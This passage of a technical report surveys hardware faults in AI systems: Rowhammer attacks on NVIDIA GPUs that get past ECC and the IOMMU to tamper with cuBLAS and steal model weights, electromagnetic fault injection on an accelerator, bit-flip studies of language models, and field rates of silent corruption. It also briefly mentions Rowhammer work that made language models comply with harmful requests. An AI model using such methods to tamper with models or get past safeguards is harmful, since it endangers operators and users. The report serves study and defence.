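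Hu, Brown and colleagues objected in *GDDRHammer* that GPUHammer had produced only eight bit flips. Their own attack produced about 95 per bank on the A6000, compared with two for GPUHammer. A separate team published a similar attack, GeForge, at the same time. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a press report that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a gaming card, and 202 on the A6000.

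Both attacks used the GPU's memory to reach the computer's main memory and gave the attacker control of the machine. They worked only with the IOMMU off. This hardware limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. According to the same press report, it is off by default in the BIOS, or start-up settings.

A day later, the Toronto group published *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an attack that worked even with the IOMMU on. They found that NVIDIA's driver acted on some messages from the GPU without checking them. A program that controlled the GPU's memory could forge those messages, using only the memory that the IOMMU let the GPU access, and so take over the computer.

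An attacker with this kind of access is more dangerous to a neural network than one who can only flip a few bits. GPUBreach used it to change a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while its code was in GPU memory. The accuracy of the five classifiers that GPUHammer had attacked fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, and their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were still correct, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

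Finding that instruction required a search, as does finding the most damaging bit in a network. The library had 5,436 candidate instructions, and none of 1,000 changes to randomly selected ones reduced accuracy across all the models. A systematic search found a suitable instruction in under two hours.

The team also copied a language model's weights from the memory of a running server, so keeping weights private is a weaker defence against targeted flips than it seemed. An attacker who could read the weights and write to any address could in principle carry out the exact flips that earlier studies only simulated. The paper's tampering experiments used image classifiers, although Lin and colleagues mention earlier Rowhammer work that made language models comply with harmful requests.

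GPUBreach still needed ECC to be off. The team found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

By August 2026 the Toronto group had a much stronger attack. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues hit the attacked rows with about 6.6 times as many activations as before. On four banks of an A6000, the old method caused 22 bit flips and the new one caused 57,247. The increase is probably so steep because only the weakest cells flip near the threshold, while many more flip somewhat above it.

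They tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, all with ECC off. The table also shows how often two or three bit flips fell within the same 16 bytes, the amount of data they believe each ECC codeword protects.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | about 72,800 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | about 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | about 377,600 | 306 | 2 |
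| RTX A6000 | about 114,500 | 53 | 0 |

The figures per gigabyte are scaled up from four banks, which together hold a quarter or half a gigabyte depending on the card. The figures for double and triple flips are actual counts, with totals of 387 double flips and 2 triple flips. Earlier attacks produced between 16 and 758 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, and the best attack on DDR4 computer memory has produced about 550,000 per gigabyte.

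A rough calculation shows why triple flips are so rare. The four banks of the A5000 contain about 16.8 million groups of 16 bytes, and the attack flipped 94,389 bits in them, or about 0.0056 per group. If flips land independently, the expected number of groups with exactly *k* flips is approximately

N × λ^k / k!

where *N* is the number of groups and λ the average number of flips in each. That gives about 265 groups with two flips and 0.5 with three, close to the 306 and 2 that the group found. Even under a very strong attack, then, a double flip is hundreds of times more likely than a triple one.

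SECDED reports a double flip as an uncorrectable error, but it can miscorrect a triple flip as if it were a single one and let the program continue with wrong data. On these workstation cards, an uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, and the card needs a reset before anyone can use it again.

Lin and colleagues attacked four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on over several days. The attacks caused 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent error, and the GPU crashed about once an hour. One bank had its ninth uncorrectable error within 18 hours, after which the card marked itself as eligible for return as defective.

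According to the paper, only one of the four cards, the A6000, had ECC on. The other three were rented, and the cloud provider did not let customers enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* instead reports that the 387 double flips happened with ECC on, and that the attack worked on all four cards with it on.

The experiment also provides evidence about NVIDIA's unpublished ECC design. The hardware sometimes corrected two flips within the same 32 bytes, which a single SECDED codeword covering all 32 could not do. This suggests that each codeword covers 16 data bytes, even though its eight check bits are too few for a full SECDED code. With so few check bits, most triple flips would look like a single flip and go undetected.

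ECC did not stop the group from taking over the computer. With the silent error, the GPUBreach method worked much as before, even with the IOMMU on. Double flips could also be used, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after detecting one, and a program can still use the corrupted data in that time. If that data is a page table, the program has enough time to take over the computer, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable weak cells on the A6000 took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

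The 10-millisecond delay matters much less for a model's weights, since the model stops almost at once. Changing weights silently with Rowhammer alone requires a triple flip, and the attack produced one in days of work on about 1% of the card. But an attacker who has taken over the computer can change the weights without Rowhammer, and ECC doesn't prevent this because it computes valid check bits for whatever a program writes.

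NVIDIA updated its advice on 21 August 2026, and OSG (2026), the security team of a US network for shared research computing, summarised the new notice. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It also tells customers to turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. It recommends data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

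### Glitching a chip from outside

Someone who can physically reach a device has other ways to cause faults. A brief drop in the supply voltage slows the circuits, so the chip may store a result before it is ready. Disturbing the clock, the signal that times each step, can also leave the circuits too little time to finish. A laser creates stray charge in a small area of exposed silicon, and a pulse from a coil induces currents in the chip's wiring without contact. These methods matter mostly for edge devices, the small computers in cameras, robots and factory equipment, because strangers may be able to handle them.

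Researchers have used lasers to cause faults in a neural network on a microcontroller. Researchers have also found that some layers of a network are more sensitive than others when reconfigurable chips run below their normal voltage. The most detailed recent experiment used electromagnetic pulses. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) attacked a USB accelerator for image recognition. They removed its case, held a coil 1 millimetre wide just above the chip, and sent one pulse per trial.

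They first ran about 16,000 trials to find settings and positions at which pulses had an effect. For the main experiment, they picked one sensitive spot and tested three image classifiers there. The pulse came one second after the network started running in half the trials, and one second before in the other half. They measured accuracy on 512 pictures in each trial and reloaded the network between trials.

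They sorted the results into four classes. A trial counted as unchanged if accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal, and as minor damage if it changed by one to 50 points. Major damage meant a fall of more than 50 points that lasted until someone reloaded the network. In a device failure, the stick stopped responding properly and had to be switched off and on. The table gives the number of trials out of 256 in each row.

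| Network and time of pulse | Unchanged | Minor damage | Major damage | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during use | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, during use | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, during use | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, before use | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, before use | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, before use | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

Major damage occurred in 18% to 31% of trials, depending on the network and the timing. Accuracy fell below 5%, but the stick continued to return answers and reported no error. Pulses before use caused about as much major damage as pulses during use, so a network can be damaged while idle in memory. Reloading the network restored its accuracy every time.

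ResNet-50 collapsed in two ways in the 22 cases of major damage for which the team recorded full outputs. In 12 of them, the output values hit the limits of the number format and the network gave every picture the same label. In the other 10, the values stayed in their normal range and the network still used about 350 labels, compared with 640 normally. Its labels matched those of the undamaged network on about 23% of the pictures. Software that looks only for extreme values would miss this second kind of damage.

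The rates apply to a spot that Kučerák and colleagues selected because pulses there often caused errors without stopping the device. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random points before use, only three caused clear major damage. They tested only one stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison. They could not tell whether the pulses had corrupted the weights, the program or the chip's settings. Electromagnetic pulses cause some of the same kinds of fault as radiation and unstable power, but these rates do not measure how often such faults happen in normal use.

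### Who is exposed, and is HBM safe?

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU. To damage someone else's model directly, as GPUHammer did, the attacker also has to share the card with that person, and both users' data must sit in the same memory bank. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature prevents this by giving each user separate memory channels. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also prevents it, by giving a whole GPU to one customer. Taking over the computer requires only a malicious program on a machine with a vulnerable GPU, not a shared card.

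The card's memory must also be vulnerable, and not all GDDR6 memory is. GPUThor found no flips on several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10 and L4, or on the RTX 4090, which uses a variant called GDDR6X. Attacks on the four vulnerable workstation cards succeeded in about a minute with ECC off. Only one of those cards was tested with ECC on, and that attack took days of preparation and mostly ended in crashes.

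As of December 2026, no published Rowhammer attack appears to have flipped bits on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer failed on the A100 and GPUThor failed on the A30, both data-centre cards, although GPUThor tested only one gigabyte of the A30's memory. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA says HBM2e cards showed no flips under GPUThor's attack.

However, HBM chips are not physically immune. In laboratory tests outside a GPU, HBM2 had a Rowhammer threshold of around 20,000 activations, not far above the A6000's 12,300. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) found a related effect, in which repeated access disturbs cells along the columns of a chip instead of those in neighbouring rows. In four HBM2 chips, it caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips as ordinary charge leakage. Those tests left the cells without a refresh for one to four seconds, far longer than a working GPU would, so they do not demonstrate a working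 attack.

HBM cards may resist today's attacks because the memory has better defences, or because its internal ECC hides single flips. The failed attempts are weak evidence that these cards will resist future attacks. On one A6000, the older attack found only 22 flips, while its successor found more than 57,000. A slightly weaker version of the older attack might have found none. On newer data-centre cards with HBM3, an attacker would also have to produce errors that get past both the memory's internal ECC and the GPU's own.

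## What do random faults do to language models?

Most random faults have little or no effect on a language model's output, but a few ruin it. In the largest set of tests, one fault lowered scores by about 2% on average. Much of that loss seems to come from faults in the top exponent bit of a floating-point number. Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent bit, and models that use them usually still work after even millions of random bit flips.

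### How a random-injection test works

Researchers first choose a fault model, a rule for what goes wrong, such as "one bit flips in one stored weight". Software then picks a place at random, for instance a block, a layer in that block, a number in that layer and a bit in that number. The language model processes the same input with and without the flip, and the researchers compare the outputs. They then restore the bit and repeat the test somewhere else.

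The comparison works only if the model always gives the same output when there is no fault. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so researchers make the model always take the highest-scoring token instead.

A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion weight bits, too many to test one by one, so Sun and colleagues tested a random sample. They ran over 13 million fault injections, which took about 4,800 GPU hours, on models that mostly had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. They cut each benchmark down to 100 questions or texts. On multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, they ran each question 1,000 times, with a different fault each time.

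Most studies use two kinds of fault. A memory fault changes a stored weight, which stays wrong for the whole response. A computation fault changes one activation just after the model calculates it.

### The odds of hitting the top exponent bit

Sun and colleagues simulated a memory fault by flipping two random bits in the same weight. ECC cannot repair such a fault but would normally detect it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) describes a real case in which a double flip in the memory of an H100, a data-centre GPU, ended a user's job. The driver is also meant to stop the bad data from spreading, but this can fail, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li mostly flipped one bit, because some GPUs and on-chip memories lack full ECC.

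The choice between one flip and two matters because two flips are twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit. A 16-bit weight has one such bit, so a single random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting it, or 6.25%. Flipping two different bits at random raises the chance to 2 in 16, or 12.5%.

Two random flips in one ECC codeword would usually land in different weights. A codeword with 256 data bits holds 16 weights, so both flips hit the same weight only about 6% of the time. Landing in different weights barely changes the chance that at least one flip hits a top exponent bit, which is still about 12%.

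Huang, Di and Li tested bit flips in Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights. Its average score on 13 tasks was 65.54% without faults, 63.97% with one flip in a weight and 61.92% with two. The second flip slightly more than doubled the drop, from 1.6 points to 3.6. Two flips are about twice as likely as one to hit the top exponent bit, so the drop should roughly double if that bit causes most of the damage.

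The same reasoning helps explain why some number formats are safer. Both Sun and colleagues and Huang, Di and Li found BF16 the most fragile. FP32, the 32-bit format, covers the same range of values, but a random flip hits its top exponent bit only 1 time in 32, compared with 1 in 16 for BF16. FP16 was safer than either, since its smaller exponent limits how large a corrupted value can become. Integer weights were the safest. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, kept nearly 100% of its normal accuracy when Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in its 4-bit and 8-bit versions.

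### How much accuracy do models lose?

Sun and colleagues divided each score with faults by the score without them, so the losses they report are relative. A fall from 80% to 76% accuracy would count as a 5% loss. The average loss across all their tests was 2.28%. The largest was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, lost 9.36% in the same test.

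Memory faults did more damage than computation faults, even when both involved two bit flips. A corrupted weight affects the same output of its layer for every token, and the next layer spreads the error to everything else. A corrupted activation belongs to only one token, and the next rescaling step often shrinks the error before it reaches other tokens.

Performance fell by 3.2% on average on tasks that required the model to write text, compared with 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks. In a multiple-choice test, the software only compares the model's scores for the listed options, so a small error rarely changes which option scores highest. In a written answer, a wrong token becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the rest. Sun and colleagues show a solution in which a fault changed a plus sign to a minus in the second step, making the final answer wrong.

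On mathematics problems, faults reduced accuracy less when the models wrote out their steps than when Sun and colleagues told them to give only the final number. With the steps written out, computation faults barely changed the final accuracy, apparently because the models sometimes noticed or worked around a wrong step. Memory faults still reduced it by about a tenth.

Sun and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much damage the faults caused.

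The two main studies disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts", are more fragile than ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues found such a model slightly more fragile on multiple-choice questions, because an error could change which experts handled later steps. Huang, Di and Li found the opposite for memory faults. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, memory faults while the model read the prompt lowered the ordinary Phi model's score by 2.3 points and the mixture-of-experts version's by 1.5. They attribute the smaller drop to faults landing in experts that the model did not use. The differences are small, and the studies used different models, number formats and numbers of bit flips, so neither result settles the question.

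### Gibberish and fluent mistakes

Accuracy scores can miss a decline in text quality. Sun and colleagues read the outputs and distinguished distorted ones, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens, from subtly wrong ones, which read normally but contain false information or a faulty step.

On GSM8K, memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, while computation faults distorted only about 1%. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, since Falcon3-7B produced less gibberish. If so, the 13.28% is close to both the 1-in-8 chance of hitting the top exponent bit and the model's 13.09% loss of accuracy. The simplest explanation is that flipping this bit nearly always ruined the answer and that most other flips had no effect. Flips confined to the mantissa never distorted an output. Falcon3-7B had the same chance of a flip in the top exponent bit but lost less accuracy, so some models can still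 answer correctly after such a flip.

Subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones in all the other combinations of model and fault type. But Sun and colleagues classed an answer as wrong if it differed from the correct answer, rather than from the model's answer without a fault. Unless they removed the problems that the models already got wrong, the subtly wrong answers include mistakes that the faults didn't cause. That would also explain why even flips in the lowest mantissa bits are listed among the causes.

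Average scores also understate visible damage in models that generate video. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* reports that a single fault reduced overall performance by at most 3.7%, but 7% to 28% of faults caused visible errors, such as an extra object in the scene. Memory faults and BF16 were again the worst cases.

### When and where a fault does most damage

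A language model first reads the whole prompt and fills the KV cache, a stage called prefill. It then calculates the first token of its response, and after that the remaining tokens one at a time. Huang, Di and Li injected single bit flips at each stage in three FP16 models: Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for four of their 13 tasks. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions, and HumanEval contains programming problems.

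| Fault | ARC | BoolQ | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 83.7 | 61.2 | 42.4 |
| Computation, prefill | 75.7 | 82.8 | 60.4 | 40.2 |
| Computation, first token | 73.4 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 38.5 |
| Computation, later token | 76.2 | 83.7 | 60.5 | 42.0 |
| Memory, prefill | 74.9 | 82.1 | 59.3 | 38.2 |
| Memory, first token | 75.8 | 83.1 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Memory, later token | 76.3 | 83.7 | 60.2 | 41.9 |

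On ARC and BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so a fault after it makes almost no difference. A computation fault does the most harm while the model calculates that token, whereas a memory fault does more harm during prefill, when the corrupted weight affects every token of the prompt. The largest loss in the table is five points on HumanEval, about 12% of the models' normal score.

Faults do much more harm at some points in a long answer than at others. For one GSM8K problem, Huang, Di and Li injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these points but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect the sensitive tokens are those used in the calculation, such as numbers, rather than words like "the".

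The damage also depends on where the fault occurs. Computation faults that hit the first token did the most damage in the last three or four blocks, where few later steps remain to shrink the error, but the difference was small. On ARC, Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in its first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with faults in the last three. The type of layer mattered more. In the final block, the most fragile layer was the one that compresses the perceptron's intermediate values back into a shorter list. Faults there lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

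Other studies rank the parts of a model differently. Chai and colleagues found that the most fragile part was the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible token. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that attention and the perceptrons were the most fragile. The two studies measured fragility differently. Chai and colleagues measured how often a fault that had already changed a part's output also changed the model's answer. Wen and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the bits in each part, so larger parts received more flips, and the perceptrons usually hold over 60% of the weights.

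### Faults in the GPU's instructions

Changing a weight or activation in software can make the model's answer wrong, but it rarely crashes the program. Real faults can also corrupt the memory addresses that the GPU uses to find data. Chai and colleagues simulated this by flipping bits in registers just before an instruction read them, while six small models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights ran on an A100 GPU.

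With one flip, 21.7% of runs went wrong, averaged over the models. With eight flips, 85.6% did. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a problem, the expected share for eight would be

1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 ≈ 86%

The match suggests that the flips mostly acted separately and did not make each other worse.

Many of the failures were crashes, which also accounted for most of the increase in failures with more flips. Integer instructions often calculate memory addresses, so a flip there tends to send the program to an address it isn't allowed to use, and the GPU stops it. Flips in floating-point instructions caused 59% of the silent errors. Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors and found that 89% came from wrong numerical values and 11% from reading or writing the wrong place in memory.

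Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit register again had an unusually large effect, causing silent errors in about 24% of runs on the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. In one case, the flip turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10^37. Most flips of this bit still did not silently change the output, because some crashed the program, some hit registers that did not hold floating-point numbers, and a corrupted value in a register usually lasts for only a few instructions.

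Chai and colleagues found GSM8K fairly resistant to faults, while Sun and colleagues found it the most fragile of their tasks. In some of Chai's smaller models, about 60% of runs on GSM8K still gave the right answer after eight bit flips. But Chai's tests used a single problem that the model reliably solved without faults. GPT-2 solves only about 1% of GSM8K, so its problem must have been unusually easy for it. Chai's flips were also brief, whereas the worst losses in Sun's tests came from weights that stayed wrong throughout the solution. Sun's result is therefore the better guide to how stored faults affect mathematics in general.

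Neither method closely reproduces the faults of a defective circuit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes a simulation of a data-centre GPU in which one point in a circuit was stuck at 0 or 1 while small test programs ran. About half of the corrupted results were zero, because faults in control circuits often prevented a calculation. Only 1% were infinity or "not a number". Exponent bits flipped least often, and the wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in the output. A fault in the control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the results from one of the GPU's processing units.

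Tests that flip one random bit of an activation therefore probably overestimate how often a faulty circuit produces a huge number and underestimate how many numbers it damages. These findings apply to permanent faults in logic circuits and provide little evidence about flips in stored weights.

### Many flips at once

Some researchers set a bit error rate instead of a number of flips. Each bit then flips independently with the same small probability, so a larger model gets more flips. In *Rotated Robustness*, Deng Liu and Song Chen used a rate of 3 × 10^(−4), or three flips per 10,000 bits. They ran 500 trials on the 8-bit OPT-125M, each with different random flips. The affected layers have about 85 million weights, so each trial involved roughly 200,000 flips.

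The model's perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials. It rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%), which Liu and Chen counted as catastrophic failures, and the highest value was 6,442.

In the trials that Liu and Chen traced, every bit flip that could cause the collapse on its own hit a weight that multiplies one particular activation. That activation's size reached about 6, while the activations around it were mostly below 0.2, so the same error in a weight had at least 30 times as much effect there. Liu and Chen then mixed the activations so that no single one was so large, and adjusted the weights to match. After this change, they saw no catastrophic failures in 1,000 trials on each of four other models, which supports their explanation.

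These results give a rough estimate of how rare the dangerous bits are. Suppose each of the 26 failures came from a single dangerous bit. A failure rate of 5.2% then implies an average of about 0.053 dangerous flips per trial, and dividing by the error rate gives

0.053 / (3 × 10^(−4)) ≈ 180 dangerous bits

out of about 680 million. One random flip would therefore have about one chance in four million of destroying the model. The true chance would be lower if some failures needed several flips.

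The failure rate also depends on the model. At the same error rate, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of 1,000 trials and Llama-2-7B in 0.1%. Both models have about seven billion weights, so each trial involved more than 15 million bit flips.

Wen and colleagues found that models collapsed at far lower error rates. They tested models with 1 to 8 billion weights on competition mathematics and programming, at error rates from 10^(−12) to 10^(−4), with ten trials per setting. They sorted the bad answers into four types: meaningless tokens, drifting into another language, faulty reasoning in coherent text, and stopping too early. In mathematics, faulty reasoning was the most common type at low error rates. Language drift and early stopping appeared at intermediate rates, and meaningless tokens predominated at high ones. In programming, the change was abrupt, and above 10^(−9) every bad answer consisted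 of meaningless tokens.

Different number formats can explain most of the gap between the two studies. Liu and Chen flipped bits only in 8-bit integer weights and left the floating-point scales alone. Wen and colleagues discuss floating-point weights, which a flip can make enormous. The table gives the expected number of flips in a model with seven billion 16-bit floating-point weights.

| Bit error rate | Flips in all weight bits | Flips in top exponent bits |
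|---|---|---|
| 10^(−12) | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| 10^(−11) | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| 10^(−10) | 11 | 0.7 |
| 10^(−9) | 112 | 7 |
| 10^(−8) | 1,120 | 70 |

As the bit error rate rises from 10^(−10) to 10^(−9), such a model goes from probably having no flipped top exponent bit to almost certainly having several. Wen and colleagues saw programming answers collapse in about the same range. They attribute the abrupt change to the strict syntax of code, but this better explains why a damaged program fails to run than why a model writes meaningless tokens.

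The table also casts doubt on their results at the lowest rates. At 10^(−12), about 89% of runs with a model of this size would contain no flips, and the share would be even higher for the smaller models. Most of the faulty reasoning at that rate must therefore be ordinary mistakes, unless Wen and colleagues excluded answers that were already wrong without faults. Their evidence that very light corruption produces coherent false reasoning is much weaker than their solid evidence that heavy corruption produces gibberish.

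### Why the average misleads

An average loss of 2% can come from a few faults that make a model useless while the rest do nothing, rather than from every fault making it slightly worse. The results for Phi on BoolQ fit this pattern. Huang, Di and Li report that random computation faults during prefill reduced accuracy from 84.00% to 82.71%, but when they tested each bit position separately, flips in the top exponent bit reduced it to 62.79%.

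Each of the 16 positions is equally likely in the random test, so if *A* is the average accuracy for the other 15,

82.71 = (1/16) × 62.79 + (15/16) × *A*

which gives *A* ≈ 84.0, the same as without faults. On average, then, flips in the other 15 positions cost nothing, and flips in the top exponent bit cost about 21 points. The scores for individual positions are noisy, since one of them was almost nine points above the fault-free score, but the gap at the top exponent bit also appeared in the other models and on ARC.

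When the fault is in a stored weight, it matters in practice whether the damage is spread evenly across copies of the model or concentrated in a few. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with one random flip in its weights, and average accuracy falls by 2%. Users would hardly notice if every copy were slightly worse, but the same average could mean that about 20 copies might give useless answers to every request until someone reloaded them, while the other 980 worked normally.

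Small tests can easily miss failures this rare. OPT-125M collapsed in 5.2% of trials, so there would be about a 59% chance of no collapses in a ten-trial test. Even after 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Studies that report an average score should also report at least the share of faults that caused severe damage and the number of trials used to estimate that share.

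## How often do uncorrected faults reach models in the field?

In the most careful record so far, GPUs silently corrupted training runs about once every two million GPU-hours. That is one incident in over 200 years for a single GPU, or one about every eight days for a cluster of 10,000. Memory errors that the hardware detects but cannot repair are roughly 6 to 22 times as common, and they normally stop the program instead of changing its answers. None of these records measures safety behaviour, and they come from training clusters and shared supercomputers, not from the machines that answer users' requests.

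### Silent corruption over 35 million GPU-hours

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports incidents detected by AEGIS, a checking program used in language-model training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, including jobs on around 10,000 GPUs. Training software already does some calculations twice to save memory, and AEGIS checks that both results match bit for bit. It also checks some matrix multiplications against a checksum, a total that the correct result should match apart from rounding. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation and counts an incident only if the repeat gives a different result.

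Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of them caused a visible failure, such as a loss that turned into "not a number". The rate is

18 / 35,000,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10^(−7) incidents per GPU-hour

This is probably a slight undercount. AEGIS ran checksum tests on only a sample of calculations, and other tests later found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, as operators removed the faulty GPUs. A fleet without such checks would keep its faulty GPUs, so the early rate of one incident per 1.3 million GPU-hours may be a better estimate for it. The paper's description of its test hardware omits the GPU model.

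Every incident came from a lasting defect that the team could reproduce on the same GPU, though often with difficulty. On one GPU, the team trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run differed from the rest. They traced the error to a matrix multiplication that failed at an estimated rate of 2 × 10^(−9), and only for inputs in certain ranges. When the correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

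Lei and colleagues examined eight of the faulty machines in detail. Seven had defects in their arithmetic, which ECC does not check. In the eighth, one bit of a number stored in HBM flipped, and ECC neither corrected nor reported it, although it is designed to correct single flips. The team suspects that the ECC itself failed. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a second ByteDance study, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs and ruled out memory as a source of their silent errors. Silent memory faults therefore seem to be a small share of the total.

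### Meta's and Google's earlier figures

Before these studies, the main public evidence came from two companies' accounts of training their own models. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Lockwood, whose website collects reliability figures for large computers, lists 419 unplanned interruptions during 54 days of that training. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 72 to HBM3 memory, 19 to memory on the GPU chip, and six to silent data corruption.

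The run used at most 21.2 million GPU-hours, so Meta recorded at least one silent corruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. This rate is lower than ByteDance's, but Meta counted only corruption that interrupted the job. At ByteDance, five out of six incidents caused no visible failure. If Meta missed the same share, the true number of corruptions would be about 36, or one per 590,000 GPU-hours. This correction is very rough, because it relies on only three visible incidents at ByteDance and assumes that the two companies noticed the same kinds of trouble.

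Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Google trained them on TPUs, its own AI chips, but gave no chip count with the estimate, so it can't be converted to a rate per chip. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of about 6,000 to 12,000 GPUs would have an incident every week or two.

### Errors that the hardware reports

Hardware logs cover many more machines, but they contain only the errors that the hardware detected. Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, has 448 A100 and 608 H100 GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* covers 895 days of logs for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s. To avoid counting one fault many times, it merges identical messages from the same GPU that occurred within five seconds of each other.

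Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives a newer, smaller record from the 504 B200 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a Korean language model. It lists 17 failures in 55 days, two of which were ECC errors. The table compares this record with those above. Meta's GPU-hours are a maximum, so its figure in the last column is too.

| Fleet | GPU | GPU-hours | What counts as an event | Events | GPU-hours per event |
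|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Not named | 35 million | Confirmed silent corruption | 18 | 1.9 million |
| Meta, Llama 3 | H100 | 21.2 million | Interruption from silent corruption | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Meta, Llama 3 | H100 | 21.2 million | Interruption from an HBM3 fault | 72 | 295,000 |
| Delta | A100 | 9.6 million | Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 282,000 |
| Delta | H100 | 2.1 million | Uncorrectable memory error | 24 | 88,000 |
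| Solar Open | B200 | 0.67 million | ECC error reported by the driver | 2 | 333,000 |

With only two events, the B200 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. The Delta figures are more reliable, but some of the events they count are misleadingly labelled "uncorrectable". NVIDIA's driver also applies that label to repeated single-bit errors at the same address, although ECC can correct each one. On the A100s, 33 of the 34 events were repeated single-bit errors and one was a double-bit error. On the H100s, 17 of the 24 were double-bit errors, or one per 124,000 GPU-hours.

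The H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable errors per GPU-hour as the A100s. Most of the difference comes from memory size, since each H100 in Delta has 96 gigabytes and each A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the H100s' error rate was about a third higher.

These errors mostly waste computing time. On Summit, an older supercomputer with 27,648 V100 GPUs, a double-bit error always ended the affected job, according to *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*.

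Errors that ECC can correct are far more common. Ko and colleagues cite a two-year Huawei study of 15,000 AI accelerators whose HBM2 had no internal ECC. The study recorded an average of 35 memory errors per device per month, though a few bad devices that repeat the same error can greatly raise such an average. Log studies usually leave out correctable errors; Delta's logs, for example, do not record single-bit errors that occur only once.

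*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) extends the evidence on A100s to 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers, observed over 67.77 million GPU-hours. Its data, like the other logs, do not include silent errors in arithmetic.

### How a training fault stays in the finished weights

Reloading a model repairs a weight that flipped in a server's memory, but not an error that entered the weights during training, because every saved copy contains that error.

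In the simplest form of training, each step changes a weight *w* using its gradient *g* and a small number η called the learning rate:

new *w* = *w* − η · *g*

If a fault adds an error *e* to the gradient, the new weight is wrong by η · *e*. The next step starts from this wrong weight, and the software has no record of the value it should have had. What happens next depends mainly on the curvature *H*, the rate at which the gradient changes:

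next error ≈ (1 − η · *H*) × current error

Later training steps shrink the error if the curvature is positive and the learning rate is small enough. The error stays if the curvature is close to zero, and grows if the curvature is negative. Many different sets of weights can have the same low loss, so training can lower the loss without returning a weight to its original path.

Large training jobs also average their gradients over many GPUs. This divides one GPU's error by the number of GPUs, but spreads the reduced error to every copy of the model. The copies still match afterwards, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

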